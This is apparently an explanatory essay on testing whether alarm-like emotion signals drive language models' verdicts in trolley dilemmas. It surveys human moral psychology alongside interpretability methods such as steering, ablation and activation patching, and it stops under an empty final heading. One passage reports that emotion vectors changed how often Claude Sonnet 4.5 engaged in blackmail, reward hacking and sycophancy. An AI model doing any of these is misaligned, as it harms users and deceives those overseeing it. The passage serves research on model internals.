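# Testing whether alarm-like signals drive language models' verdicts in trolley-style dilemmas

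## Sacrificial dilemmas and the tools for editing a model's internal activity

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several others. The best-known examples belong to the trolley problem, which philosophers devised to work out when such a trade is permissible, and which psychologists later used to study how people make moral judgments. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that an alarm-like emotion causes many objections to the trade, and that those objections therefore deserve less trust than people give them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also accept some sacrifices and object to others. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, so they can test whether anything like an alarm causes its objections.

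### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track beside a large man. If the bystander pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to both cases from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the man, and in every country more people chose to divert than to push. The respondents were volunteers on a website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the order of the two cases is more reliable than the exact percentages. In most earlier studies, a majority opposed pushing.

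Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), sorts such answers by the kind of justification that suits them. "Do not push" is a deontological verdict because rights and duties justify it most naturally, while "One death is better than five" is a utilitarian verdict (Greene's term is "consequentialist") because it rests on weighing costs and benefits. The labels describe only the verdict, so a person or a model can give a deontological verdict without holding any theory of duty.

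The cases differ in two ways that matter here. Pushing the man takes personal force, which *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines as force that the agent's muscles generate and that acts directly on the victim, through the hands or a rigid object. Hitting a switch does not apply personal force to anyone. The death also plays a different role in each case. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving the five. On the side track, the worker's death is a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if the track were empty.

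Greene and colleagues tested these two features separately. They first kept the harm as a means and varied how the victim fell: a push by hand, a push with a pole, or a trap door that the agent opens with a switch, either beside the victim or at a distance. People rated the pole push as less acceptable than the trap door with the switch nearby. Neither touching the victim nor distance made a significant difference. A second set of cases, about throwing a passenger out of an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers, showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing by hand scored 2.28, pushing with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that the passenger fell out 3.3.

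The next experiment crossed personal force with the means/side-effect distinction. In one version, the trolley goes onto a looped side track, and only the body of the person there keeps it from coming back round to the five, so the harm is a means but involves no personal force. In another, the agent has to run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off on the way, using personal force but causing the harm as a side effect. People rated both about as acceptable as a version with neither feature. Ratings fell when the agent deliberately pushed the person out of the way. A reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas also found that personal force lowered ratings only when the harm was a means, but in those dilemmas harm as a means lowered ratings somewhat even without personal force. So the two features seem to lower ratings mainly in combination, and it is less clear how much the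 means/side-effect distinction matters alone.

A rating doesn't show why people object, though. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) points out that a case with personal force could draw more objections because people are more reluctant to harm, less inclined to save the larger number, or both.

Greene's explanation is that the thought of an "up close and personal" killing triggers an alarm-like emotion, which is felt as a command not to act, whereas a currency-like emotion would be only one consideration to weigh against others. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) argues that this cause matters because people don't ordinarily regard personal force as morally relevant. If someone beside the tracks asked for advice, nobody would reply that it depends on whether they have to push. If such a feature produces the verdict,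 Greene thinks the verdict may not be worth defending.

Models share at least part of the human pattern. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) gave people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 ten scenarios with mild harms, such as closing a park for renovation. Both the people and the models rated an action as less permissible when the harm was a means to an end than when it was a side effect. Very different processes could produce these similar answers.

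### From a prompt to an answer

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs, describes the layers as identical in structure, with each one taking the current lists at every token position, doing some computation, and updating them. Engineers call these running lists the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts those scores into probabilities. If the prompt ends with the question of whether pushing the man is acceptable, the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the next token give the model's immediate verdict.

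Layers update the stream by adding to it. This makes editing practical, since an experimenter can add something too.

Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. If the list held only three numbers, the average state might be (2, 5, 1) over many frightening passages and (2, 1, 1) over many calm ones. Subtracting the calm average from the frightening one gives (0, 4, 0), so the direction for fear runs along the second number, and a new passage with a large second number probably involves something frightening. Real lists hold thousands of numbers, and a direction usually mixes most of them, but the arithmetic is the same. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) finds a moral direction by subtracting averages in this way.

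Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotion words. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each emotion, averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. Any direction computed from a set of texts can have the same problem, because the texts may differ in more than the direction's name suggests.

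### Steering, ablation and patching

Experimenters can run a model on a prompt, run it again with one change to its internal activity, and compare the answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that they can repeat the computation at will, with and without the change, which is impossible with a person's single reaction to a dilemma. Three kinds of change are relevant here.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to test whether a signal is enough to change a verdict. An experimenter might take the switch case, which a model accepts, add a harm signal, and see whether the model starts to object. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering as this kind of sufficiency test, with a coefficient that sets how strongly and which way to push. A positive result doesn't show that the signal causes the model's ordinary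 objections, because a strong enough push could make the model object to any case, and its ordinary objections may have a different cause.

Ablation removes a component of the activity or fixes it at an average value. This tests whether the signal is needed. If a model that objects to the push still objects without its harm signal, the objection did not depend on that signal alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an average a slightly more principled replacement than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. They also warn that other components sometimes compensate for the one removed, which can make it look less important than it normally is. In one study they discuss, other components made up about 70% of the lost effect.

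Activation patching replaces a model's activity on one prompt with activity recorded on a matched prompt. If the model's verdict changes to match the second prompt's, the replaced activity carries the difference between the two cases. The pole and trap-door versions of the footbridge dilemma would make a good pair, because both use the victim as a means but only the pole version involves personal force. Patching can find only what differs between the prompts, so it can't reveal the effect of anything they share, such as the five workers in danger.

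The direction of the swap matters. Suppose a model objects only when it registers both personal force and harm as a means. Copying one signal into a case that lacks both will change nothing, because the other is still missing, but overwriting either signal in the footbridge case will remove the objection. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that copying activity in tests whether it can restore a behaviour, while overwriting it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The human results on personal force and intention seem to resemble the two-signal case, so it would be worth patching trolley dilemmas in both directions. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study generosity, swapping activity between generous and selfish versions of a prompt. It also runs a placebo test of a related steering edit on three reasoning puzzles,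 to check whether the edit simply changes any number the model gives.

### Measuring a verdict

The verdict score is the log probability of "unacceptable" answers minus the log probability of "acceptable" answers. A higher score means more opposition to the sacrifice, and zero means the two answers are equally likely. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the score can show that an edit has weakened an objection considerably without reversing it. Suppose a model gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.60 and "acceptable" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 on other words. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20, so the score is −0.51 − (−1.20) = 0.69. The table shows this invented example alongside three edits.

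| Run | "Unacceptable" | "Acceptable" | Anything else | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Edit that reverses the verdict | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| Edit that garbles the output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Edit that makes the model decline | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than the other measures they compare, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends them. Model components add to the residual stream, and what they add there roughly adds to the logit difference. Probabilities change less evenly. Raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

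As the lower rows of the table show, garbling the output pulls the score towards zero, which looks like a weaker objection. An edit that makes the model decline to answer can leave the score unchanged. The two probabilities are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose a harm signal is high whenever a model objects to a sacrifice and low whenever it accepts one. The signal might cause the objections. Alternatively, the footbridge prompt's description of a man pushed to his death could raise the signal and separately trigger a learned rule against using people. The signal might also come after the verdict, as the model prepares to explain it. All three would produce the same correlation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes, for its own results, between whether an analyst can read moral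 information from a model's activity and the causal question of whether the model uses that information.

Two recent experiments found similar correlations but very different effects from steering, so the correlations could not have shown which edit would succeed. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity by how often it won. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with those ratings at 0.71. When the team steered with the vector, the ratings of the steered activities rose by 212 points on average, on a scale where helping to defraud elderly people scored 583 and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the model's internal state correlated at 0.77 with how settled the model was on its next action. Yet steering towards a chosen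 action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction of the same size. The paper draws a limited conclusion from this failure, because it tested only certain layers and directions and had no direction known to work in that model.

Three explanations of a model's verdict against sacrifice are worth testing in this way. The first, Greene's account applied to models, is that an alarm-like signal responds to the act and overrides the count of lives. The second is that the model applies learned rules to the structure of the case, such as who causes what and whether the death is a means, in which case an emotion signal could accompany the verdict without driving it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) offers some support for this view, having found separate directions in three models for the style of moral reasoning and for whether the judgment is favourable.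 The third is that the model only appears to object, because of a refusal to answer, a shift in the character it is playing, or the wording of the question. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), 19 of 31 responses to trolley prompts recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 gave no definite recommendation. Counting every failure to endorse the sacrifice as an objection would have produced twelve objections instead of one.

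## The view that an alarm-like signal drives the verdict

People who object to pushing the man often defend their verdict by appealing to rights and duties. Greene thinks they come up with this defense after the alarm has produced the verdict. Most of the evidence for his view comes from people, though experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that emotion signals can at least alter a model's choices.

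### Alarms and currencies

Greene thinks emotion drives the objection to the push, but he suspects that weighing harms and benefits, which favours it, is an emotional process too. The two kinds of emotion differ in how they enter the decision. Greene puts a currency-like emotion into words as "Such-and-such matters this much. Factor it in." He puts an alarm-like emotion into words as just "Don't do it!", and its function is to dominate the decision.

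Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, use food to illustrate the contrast. Wanting an ice cream on a hot day is a currency-like emotion because it gives a person a reason to buy one that they can weigh against staying slim. Disgust at the idea of eating faeces is more like an alarm, because hardly anyone is willing to negotiate about it. They suggest that some alarms may arise in the amygdala, which responds reliably to threats such as snakes, and that currency-like emotions may arise in other regions, which track the size and probability of a reward in a graded way.

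An alarm-like signal can be overridden. Greene describes students who insist that the man has an inviolable right not to be pushed, and who are then told that the trolley is heading for the detonator of a nuclear bomb that will kill half a million people. The welfare of society then starts to seem important to them again. This makes it harder to distinguish an alarm-like signal from a currency-like one, because a sufficiently heavy currency-like weight would also rule out pushing the man to save five people but allow it to save half a million. Between those numbers, each extra life should count in full against a currency-like weight, however heavy, but should make very little difference to an alarm.

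The philosopher Francesco Orsi (2012), in *Moral Judgment, Sensitivity To Reasons, and the Multi-system View*, argues that the theory's defenders have not drawn the distinction consistently. He quotes Cushman and Young describing the demands of both systems as "inherently non-negotiable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one system's demands are negotiable. He also asks what the alarm competes with. Recognising that five deaths are more than one is not yet a moral verdict, and self-control restrains a feeling only after some other process has favoured the sacrifice. This is a real gap in the theory of how people reach utilitarian verdicts, but it matters less for a test of the alarm itself. An experimenter can look for a signal that overrides the number of lives without knowing exactly how the model would otherwise have used that number.

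### An aversion to the act itself

Fiery Cushman has since developed a variant of the view that doesn't require a special kind of emotion. It draws on two ways a learning system can assign value. The system can predict the outcomes of each option and value those, or it can attach value directly to an action, based on how that sort of action has turned out before, without looking ahead. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after it has eaten its fill, because the pressing has kept its value even though the food has lost its own.

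Cushman thinks something similar happens on the footbridge. Pushing people has usually led to injury, distress and punishment, while flipping switches has not, so pushing feels bad even when it would save five lives. His account also offers an explanation for the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Diverting the trolley doesn't require the agent to adopt harming someone as a subgoal, but using the man to stop it does, and that subgoal has usually led to bad outcomes too.

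Some of the evidence comes from pretend harms. In 2012, Cushman and three colleagues asked people to perform acts such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Although nobody could have expected anyone to get hurt, the participants' blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion, more than when people watched the same act or made a similar but harmless movement. In later studies, people who said they would be upset at stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife tended to reject sacrifices in trolley-style dilemmas, even when the two tests were two years apart. Distress at bad outcomes, such as seeing a footballer break a leg, predicted those rejections weakly at best.

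A language model could plausibly learn an aversion of this kind. Its training text presumably describes pushing people off bridges as murder far more often than as rescue, and contains little that links switches to wrongdoing.

The variant also separates the claim that the signal responds to the act from the claim that it overrides everything else. Greene's alarm combines the two, but the value attached to an act might instead be added to the total along with the value of the lives. A language model might therefore have a signal that responds to pushing and contributes to its verdicts without having an alarm in Greene's full sense. In *From moral concern to moral constraint*, Cushman observes that people seem to make moral decisions with much the same mechanisms as ordinary ones, yet often feel that morality places an absolute limit on what they may do, and he considers several explanations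 for that feeling.

### Interventions on people

Greene's early brain-imaging studies found more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas like the footbridge case. That correlation doesn't establish what caused their verdicts, and the same is true of correlations between a model's internal signals and its verdicts. Better evidence comes from cases where something has altered the emotion itself.

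The most striking results come from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They have blunted emotions and reduced empathy but keep most of their general intellectual ability. In 2007, Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients who had acquired this damage on both sides of the brain as adults. According to Cushman and colleagues, the patients responded normally to impersonal dilemmas like the switch but were much more willing to accept the sacrifice in personal ones, such as the crying baby case, in which a parent hiding from soldiers must smother their own baby or let its cries give away everyone in the cellar. Greene (2009) reports in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the patients made roughly five times as many utilitarian judgments in these personal dilemmas as the comparison group.

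Ciaramelli and colleagues got consistent results in a second study of patients with this kind of damage. Mendez and colleagues had already found that most of their patients with frontotemporal dementia, another condition that blunts emotion, approved of both pushing the man and hitting the switch. That disease affects several parts of the brain, so their results are weaker evidence of which part matters.

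If an alarm causes objections to pushing but has little to do with switching, then losing the alarm should change verdicts on cases like pushing but not on cases like switching. Koenigs and colleagues observed this pattern, but they studied only six patients, and critics have raised two further problems. The first concerns the dilemmas. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) recounts how Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave the set of dilemmas to five professional philosophers, who judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. This is a serious problem for conclusions about the whole set, but probably less serious for the result that matters most here, because the patients differed from other people on the difficult personal dilemmas, and in all of those, harming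 one person would have benefited a larger number.

The second problem is the location of the damage. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza argued that it included a region Greene had linked to utilitarian judgment, so his theory should have predicted fewer utilitarian verdicts from these patients. Greene replied that the region helps suppress the emotional response, and that the patients had little response left to suppress. The reply is coherent, but Quinlan and Cohen see it as one of several cases in which the theory was adjusted to fit whatever the brain data showed.

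The patients also kept many of their objections. Like everyone else, they condemned a mother who throws her baby in a dumpster to avoid the expense of raising it. They objected to some acts that would have saved other people but broke widely understood norms, such as those against cannibalism and child prostitution. Cushman and colleagues suggest that the patients could have reasoned their way to these answers from norms they knew. If so, a person can object to a sacrifice without much of an alarm, and the alarm view can explain only some objections.

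Valdesolo and DeSteno tried to change the emotion in healthy people. Before answering the switch and footbridge dilemmas, one group watched a comedy sketch from *Saturday Night Live* and another watched a neutral clip. The researchers reasoned that if a bad feeling stops people from endorsing the push, a good feeling might partly cancel it. The comedy group was more willing to endorse pushing the man. This may be the closest thing in the human research to steering a model, since the experimenters added a feeling from outside and a verdict changed. But amusement might also make people take the question less seriously or make them readier to act in general, and researchers can't tell from a single answer about the footbridge whether one of these effects or a weakened alarm changed the verdict.

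A larger body of work tests the other half of Greene's theory, that utilitarian verdicts depend on slow, effortful thinking. His original evidence was that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed those data and showed that the difference came from a handful of cases with no good reason for the harm, which nearly everyone quickly rejected. Greene accepted that the effect was an artifact, but he and his colleagues had already run a better test. In their 2008 experiment, 82 students judged difficult personal dilemmas, and in one condition they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but had no significant effect on the speed of their deontological ones. It did not change how often they gave each verdict.

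Later results have been mixed and, on the whole, discouraging for the theory. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several experiments in which memorising dots or digits made utilitarian choices less common. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group made utilitarian judgments in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts. A separate comparison of 143 people with a distracting task and 168 without one also found no significant effect.

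Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies (14,003 participants) that tried either to reduce careful thinking, through distraction, fatigue or deadlines, or to encourage it, for example through instructions. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). In studies that used only personal dilemmas, where the theory predicts the largest effect, it was 0.03. Small studies with unfavourable results also seemed to be missing from the published literature, and one standard correction for this moved the overall estimate to −0.02.

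Other critics doubt that a fast process produces one verdict and a slow process the other. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which people answered immediately and then again after reflection. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and people switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in only about 11%. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron propose that considerations on both sides become available at the same time and that people compare them.

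The claim that utilitarian verdicts need effort now looks weak. But these studies are only indirect evidence about the alarm, because a strong feeling could still block the push even if counting lives were quick and easy. Gürçay and Baron's proposal is more of a threat to the alarm view, because it involves weighing one consideration against another, which is how a currency-like signal works.

One human experiment varied the number of lives, which bears on whether the feeling acts as a veto. Trémolière and Bonnefon asked 213 people about killing one person to save either five or 500, while the participants held a simple or a complicated pattern of dots in memory. With the complicated pattern, people endorsed killing one to save five less often, but their endorsement of killing one to save 500 did not fall. Quinlan and Cohen report that critics have pointed out that the number of lives made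 no difference with the simple pattern. An alarm might explain that result, but it does not easily explain why the number should start to matter when people have less attention to spare, because an automatic veto should be strongest then. The human evidence therefore supports Greene's claim that a feeling contributes to objections better than his claim that it overrides the count.

### Emotion signals in a language model

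The best evidence that a model has comparable signals comes from the experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues used emotion vectors to shift Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. They split 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, into two equal groups. They then steered the model only on the words naming the activities in one group and compared the resulting ratings with the original ones.

Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the ratings of the steered activities by 303 points on average, while "blissful" raised them by 212. The ratings are Elo scores, as used in chess. If they follow the standard formula, an activity previously rated equal to its rival would win about 15% of the time after steering with "hostile" and about 77% after steering with "blissful". The team repeated the experiment with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector had tracked the model's preferences beforehand,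 the more steering with it tended to shift them in the same direction (r = 0.85), so in this experiment the correlation was a good guide to the causal effect.

The design also suits Cushman's version of the view. Steering only the words for one activity attaches a feeling-like signal to the option, and the model then avoids or favours that option. An aversion to pushing would presumably work the same way, with the signal activating on the words that describe the push and making the model judge it less favourably.

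Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences and also how often it engages in blackmail, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These findings make it reasonable to expect that some emotion signal could change a moral verdict too.

These results still fall well short of demonstrating an alarm. Choosing a preferred activity is different from judging whether a bystander may kill someone, and a vector such as "hostile" may represent something much broader than alarm. The results also don't show whether the signal acts as a veto or as a weight. An average shift of 303 points could come from a signal that slightly lowered the appeal of every steered activity, or from one that ruled some out completely and left others unchanged.

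Sofroniew and colleagues add that the signals may work quite differently from human emotions, and they found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. This second finding does little to weaken the alarm view, because an alarm would only need to be active while the model reads about the push and produces its answer.

### What the view predicts for a model

If an alarm drives a model's objections, some signal should be higher when the model reads about pushing the man than when it reads about hitting the switch. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy, because the two stories differ in many ways. A more careful test would compare the pole and trap-door versions of the footbridge dilemma, which differ mainly in personal force. Greene's view implies a higher signal for the pole. Human acceptability ratings fell mostly when personal force and harm as a means occurred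 together, so a signal that explains a humanlike pattern of verdicts should also be highest for that combination. In Cushman's variant, the alarm depends on how typical an act is of harmful behaviour, so shoving the man with both hands should raise the signal more than bumping him off the bridge with one's backside, even if the force is the same. A signal that responded only to death would show none of these differences, because one person dies in every version.

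The second prediction is that the signal acts as a veto, so the number of lives saved barely affects the verdict. Some invented numbers show how a veto differs from a large penalty. Suppose the one death adds 1 point to the verdict score, each life saved subtracts 1 point, and the model objects when the score is positive. With five lives at stake, the switch case scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the model accepts the sacrifice. If pushing adds a currency-like penalty of 7 points, the footbridge case scores 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, so the model objects. An alarm could produce the same score, but it would also shrink the effect of each life saved, say to 0.02 points.

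| Lives saved | Switch | Footbridge, with a currency-like penalty | Footbridge, with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | −9 | −2 | 2.9 |
| 50 | −49 | −42 | 2.1 |

At five lives the two footbridge columns agree, so the standard dilemma cannot distinguish an alarm from a currency. With a larger penalty of 100 points, the model would still object at 50 lives, but each life would still lower the score by a full point. The alarm in this example would also give way eventually, at a little over 150 lives, which fits Greene's story about the half-million. The test should therefore measure how quickly the score falls as the number of lives rises, and compare that rate between the footbridge and switch cases. The comparison only works if the model responds to the number in the switch case, because a model that ignores the number in both cases may not be counting lives at all.

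The third prediction is that removing the signal should considerably weaken the model's objection to pushing but hardly affect its verdict on the switch, where there was little signal to remove. Koenigs and colleagues found this pattern in their patients. The alarm view also predicts that once the signal is gone, the footbridge verdict should begin to respond to the number of lives about as strongly as the switch verdict does. Removing a currency-like penalty would not produce this change. For example, removing a penalty of 7 points would lower every footbridge score by 7 but leave the rate at which the score changes with the number of lives the same.

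Adding the signal should instead affect the switch case most, because the alarm is already active in the footbridge case and strengthening it may not change much there. A model that had accepted pulling the switch should start to reject it and become less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. If the signal were only a general dislike of the option, the model would reject it without becoming less sensitive to the number of lives.

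Finally, the patients still condemned people who killed for selfish reasons. A model that has lost only its alarm-like signal should do the same. If it starts to approve of killing for convenience, the edit probably removed more than that signal.

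## The view that rules and the structure of the case drive the verdict

Before people can react with alarm to the push, they have to understand that the agent is using the man's body to stop the trolley and that this will kill him. Defenders of the rival view think this understanding is enough to produce the verdict, and that emotion, if there is any, often comes afterwards.

### Universal moral grammar

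The best-known version of the view compares morality with language. English speakers notice that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes that people judge actions similarly, by applying rules they may never have put into words. He argues that two rules can explain a very large class of trolley cases. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which allows an otherwise acceptable act to cause harm as a side effect if it does enough good.

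People apply these rules to a mental plan of the act, and doing so doesn't require a feeling. Harming the man on the footbridge is a step in the plan to save the five, so the rule against battery forbids pushing him. The worker's death on the side track is only a side effect, so double effect can allow the agent to hit the switch.

Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, accept that emotion and moral judgment often go together, but argue that the evidence doesn't show that people need emotion to judge. They think moral judgments come from people's understanding of causes and intentions. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes this as a view on which conscious reasoning and emotion both come after the judgment. *Moral judgment as information processing* adds that researchers often fail to separate intuition from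 emotion, and that the evidence for intuitive judgment is stronger than the evidence that emotion influences it. People can find open-heart surgery upsetting to watch without thinking the surgeon is doing wrong.

Cusimano, Magar and Malle (2017), in *Judgment Before Emotion*, timed people's answers to test whether moral judgments come before emotions. Participants read a one-sentence story, such as a woman spitting on the ground in front of a homeless man, and then saw a cue for a question about the event or about their own feelings. In the first experiment, 241 people took an average of 2.33 seconds to rate how bad an intentional harm was and 2.56 seconds to rate their own feelings. In three more experiments, which asked about being angry or upset, people again judged intentional harms faster than they reported their feelings. The results for accidental harms were less consistent.

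This counts against the idea that people consult a conscious feeling and then report it as a moral judgment. It is weaker evidence against Greene's view, because an alarm could influence a judgment before anyone notices feeling it, as Cusimano and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that people may need extra time to switch their attention from the story to themselves.

The more basic argument is that a mind must represent agents and intentions before it can judge what someone did. Cushman and colleagues mention this as a reason some researchers doubt that judgment depends on emotion. The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the representation might either produce the verdict directly or trigger an alarm that produces it. Greene's own results suggest that an alarm would need fairly detailed information about the case, since personal force matters mainly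 when the harm is a means to an end.

Some human verdicts are also hard to explain with the proposed rules. *Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children, lists three principles of the moral grammar: harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, harm through physical contact is worse than the same harm without contact, and harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. But in Greene's experiments, personal force lowered ratings, while touch made no significant difference. A defender could replace the contact principle with one about personal force. The rules would then predict much the same answers as Greene's alarm, and researchers couldn't tell the two views apart using surveys alone.

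The patients with ventromedial damage are harder for this view to explain. They could presumably still tell that smothering a baby is different from hitting a switch, but they accepted sacrificing someone in many more of the personal dilemmas than other people did. If rules alone produced the verdicts, blunted emotions should have made little difference. The view better explains the objections that the patients kept, such as those to cannibalism.

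### How a model could learn the rules

Mikhail thinks that people have an innate moral faculty. A model could instead learn its rules from text, which includes court judgments, philosophy and many arguments about blame. It could also learn to represent emotion without using it to reach a verdict. Stories in which someone pushes a man to his death usually contain horrified characters, so representing horror helps a model predict the next word, whether or not that representation affects its verdict.

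*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) favours an explanation of this kind. The models' answers changed between the lever and footbridge cases. The paper argues that, because models have no bodily aversion to pushing, they must have learned how human cultures describe the importance of personal force. It adds that safety training may have reinforced the pattern. This is plausible, but the lack of a body does not rule out an alarm. A signal learned from text could have the same effect as an aversion, and the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that such signals can affect a model's choices.

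A model might also have memorized that people usually object to the footbridge case. It would then need neither an alarm-like signal nor any grasp of the case's structure to give the same verdict. Testing this requires stories that weren't in its training data.

### Dilemmas generated from causal diagrams

Fränken and colleagues produced such stories from diagrams of cause and effect. In one diagram, the action leads to the good result through the harm, while in the other it causes the harm and the good result separately. GPT-4 filled in the details, such as the park renovation. The researchers also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, for instance because the city had ordered construction there, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else. The full set has 50 scenarios with eight versions each, and 100 people rated the ten scenarios that the researchers tested.

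People and models both rated avoidable harms as less permissible than harms that would have happened anyway. Among people, this effect was more than twice as large as the effect of using harm as a means. Whether someone acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference. These results give the structure view some support, because closing a park is unlikely to set off anything like an alarm, yet the causal structure affected the ratings.

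The models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are now old, and they handled the structure of the cases unreliably. When GPT-4 wrote the means and side-effect versions of a story together, it often failed to keep them distinct, so the researchers had to generate them separately.

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a larger generator that independently varies personal force, harm as a means and benefit to the agent, giving eight versions of each of its 23 dilemmas. With text prompts, using harm as a means lowered LLaMA-3.2-90B's log odds of choosing to act by 0.42, which would reduce a 50% rate of acting to about 40%. The same change had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from dilemmas with equal numbers of people on each side, so they don't show how much the distinction matters when one death would save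 five people.

The effect also depended on how the researchers presented the dilemma. When LLaMA worked from its own caption of a picture containing the scene and the text, the effect shrank to −0.24, and when it saw the picture directly, the effect was +0.06. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from deliberate reasoning to something more like intuition. But if a vivid scene triggered an alarm against using people, the picture should have strengthened the objection. The result is also hard for the structure view to explain, because the picture and the text described the same causal structure. At a minimum, a model that has the relevant information won't necessarily use it in its verdict.

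### An edit that changed judgments of intention

According to the moral grammar view, a mind works out what an agent intended and then judges the act. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) studied the Knobe effect, which complicates this order. People tend to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, even when the agent cared equally little about both. In one scenario, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies but not caring. The models rated how intentional such outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 10.

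The researchers compared three models before and after fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before fine-tuning, harmful side effects scored at most 0.51 points higher than helpful ones. Afterwards, the gap was 1.60 in Llama, 1.67 in Mistral and 3.83 in Gemma. The researchers then replaced the residual stream at one layer of each fine-tuned model with the residual stream from its earlier version on the same story. At the most effective layer, this reduced the gap to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma.

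This shows that an edit can change how a model judges intention, but it doesn't isolate a representation of intention. Replacing the residual stream at a layer replaces everything the model has computed up to that point, including any emotion signal. A gap of zero might mean that the patched model had become worse at telling the stories apart. Average scores on four general tests barely changed, although the patch lowered Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness by almost ten percentage points. The study also didn't measure whether the models judged the acts permissible.

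The Knobe effect is a problem for any strict version of the structure view. If the badness of an outcome influences a judgment of what the agent intended, some moral evaluation happens before the description of the case is complete. That early evaluation may or may not be an emotion.

### Separate directions for rules and consequences

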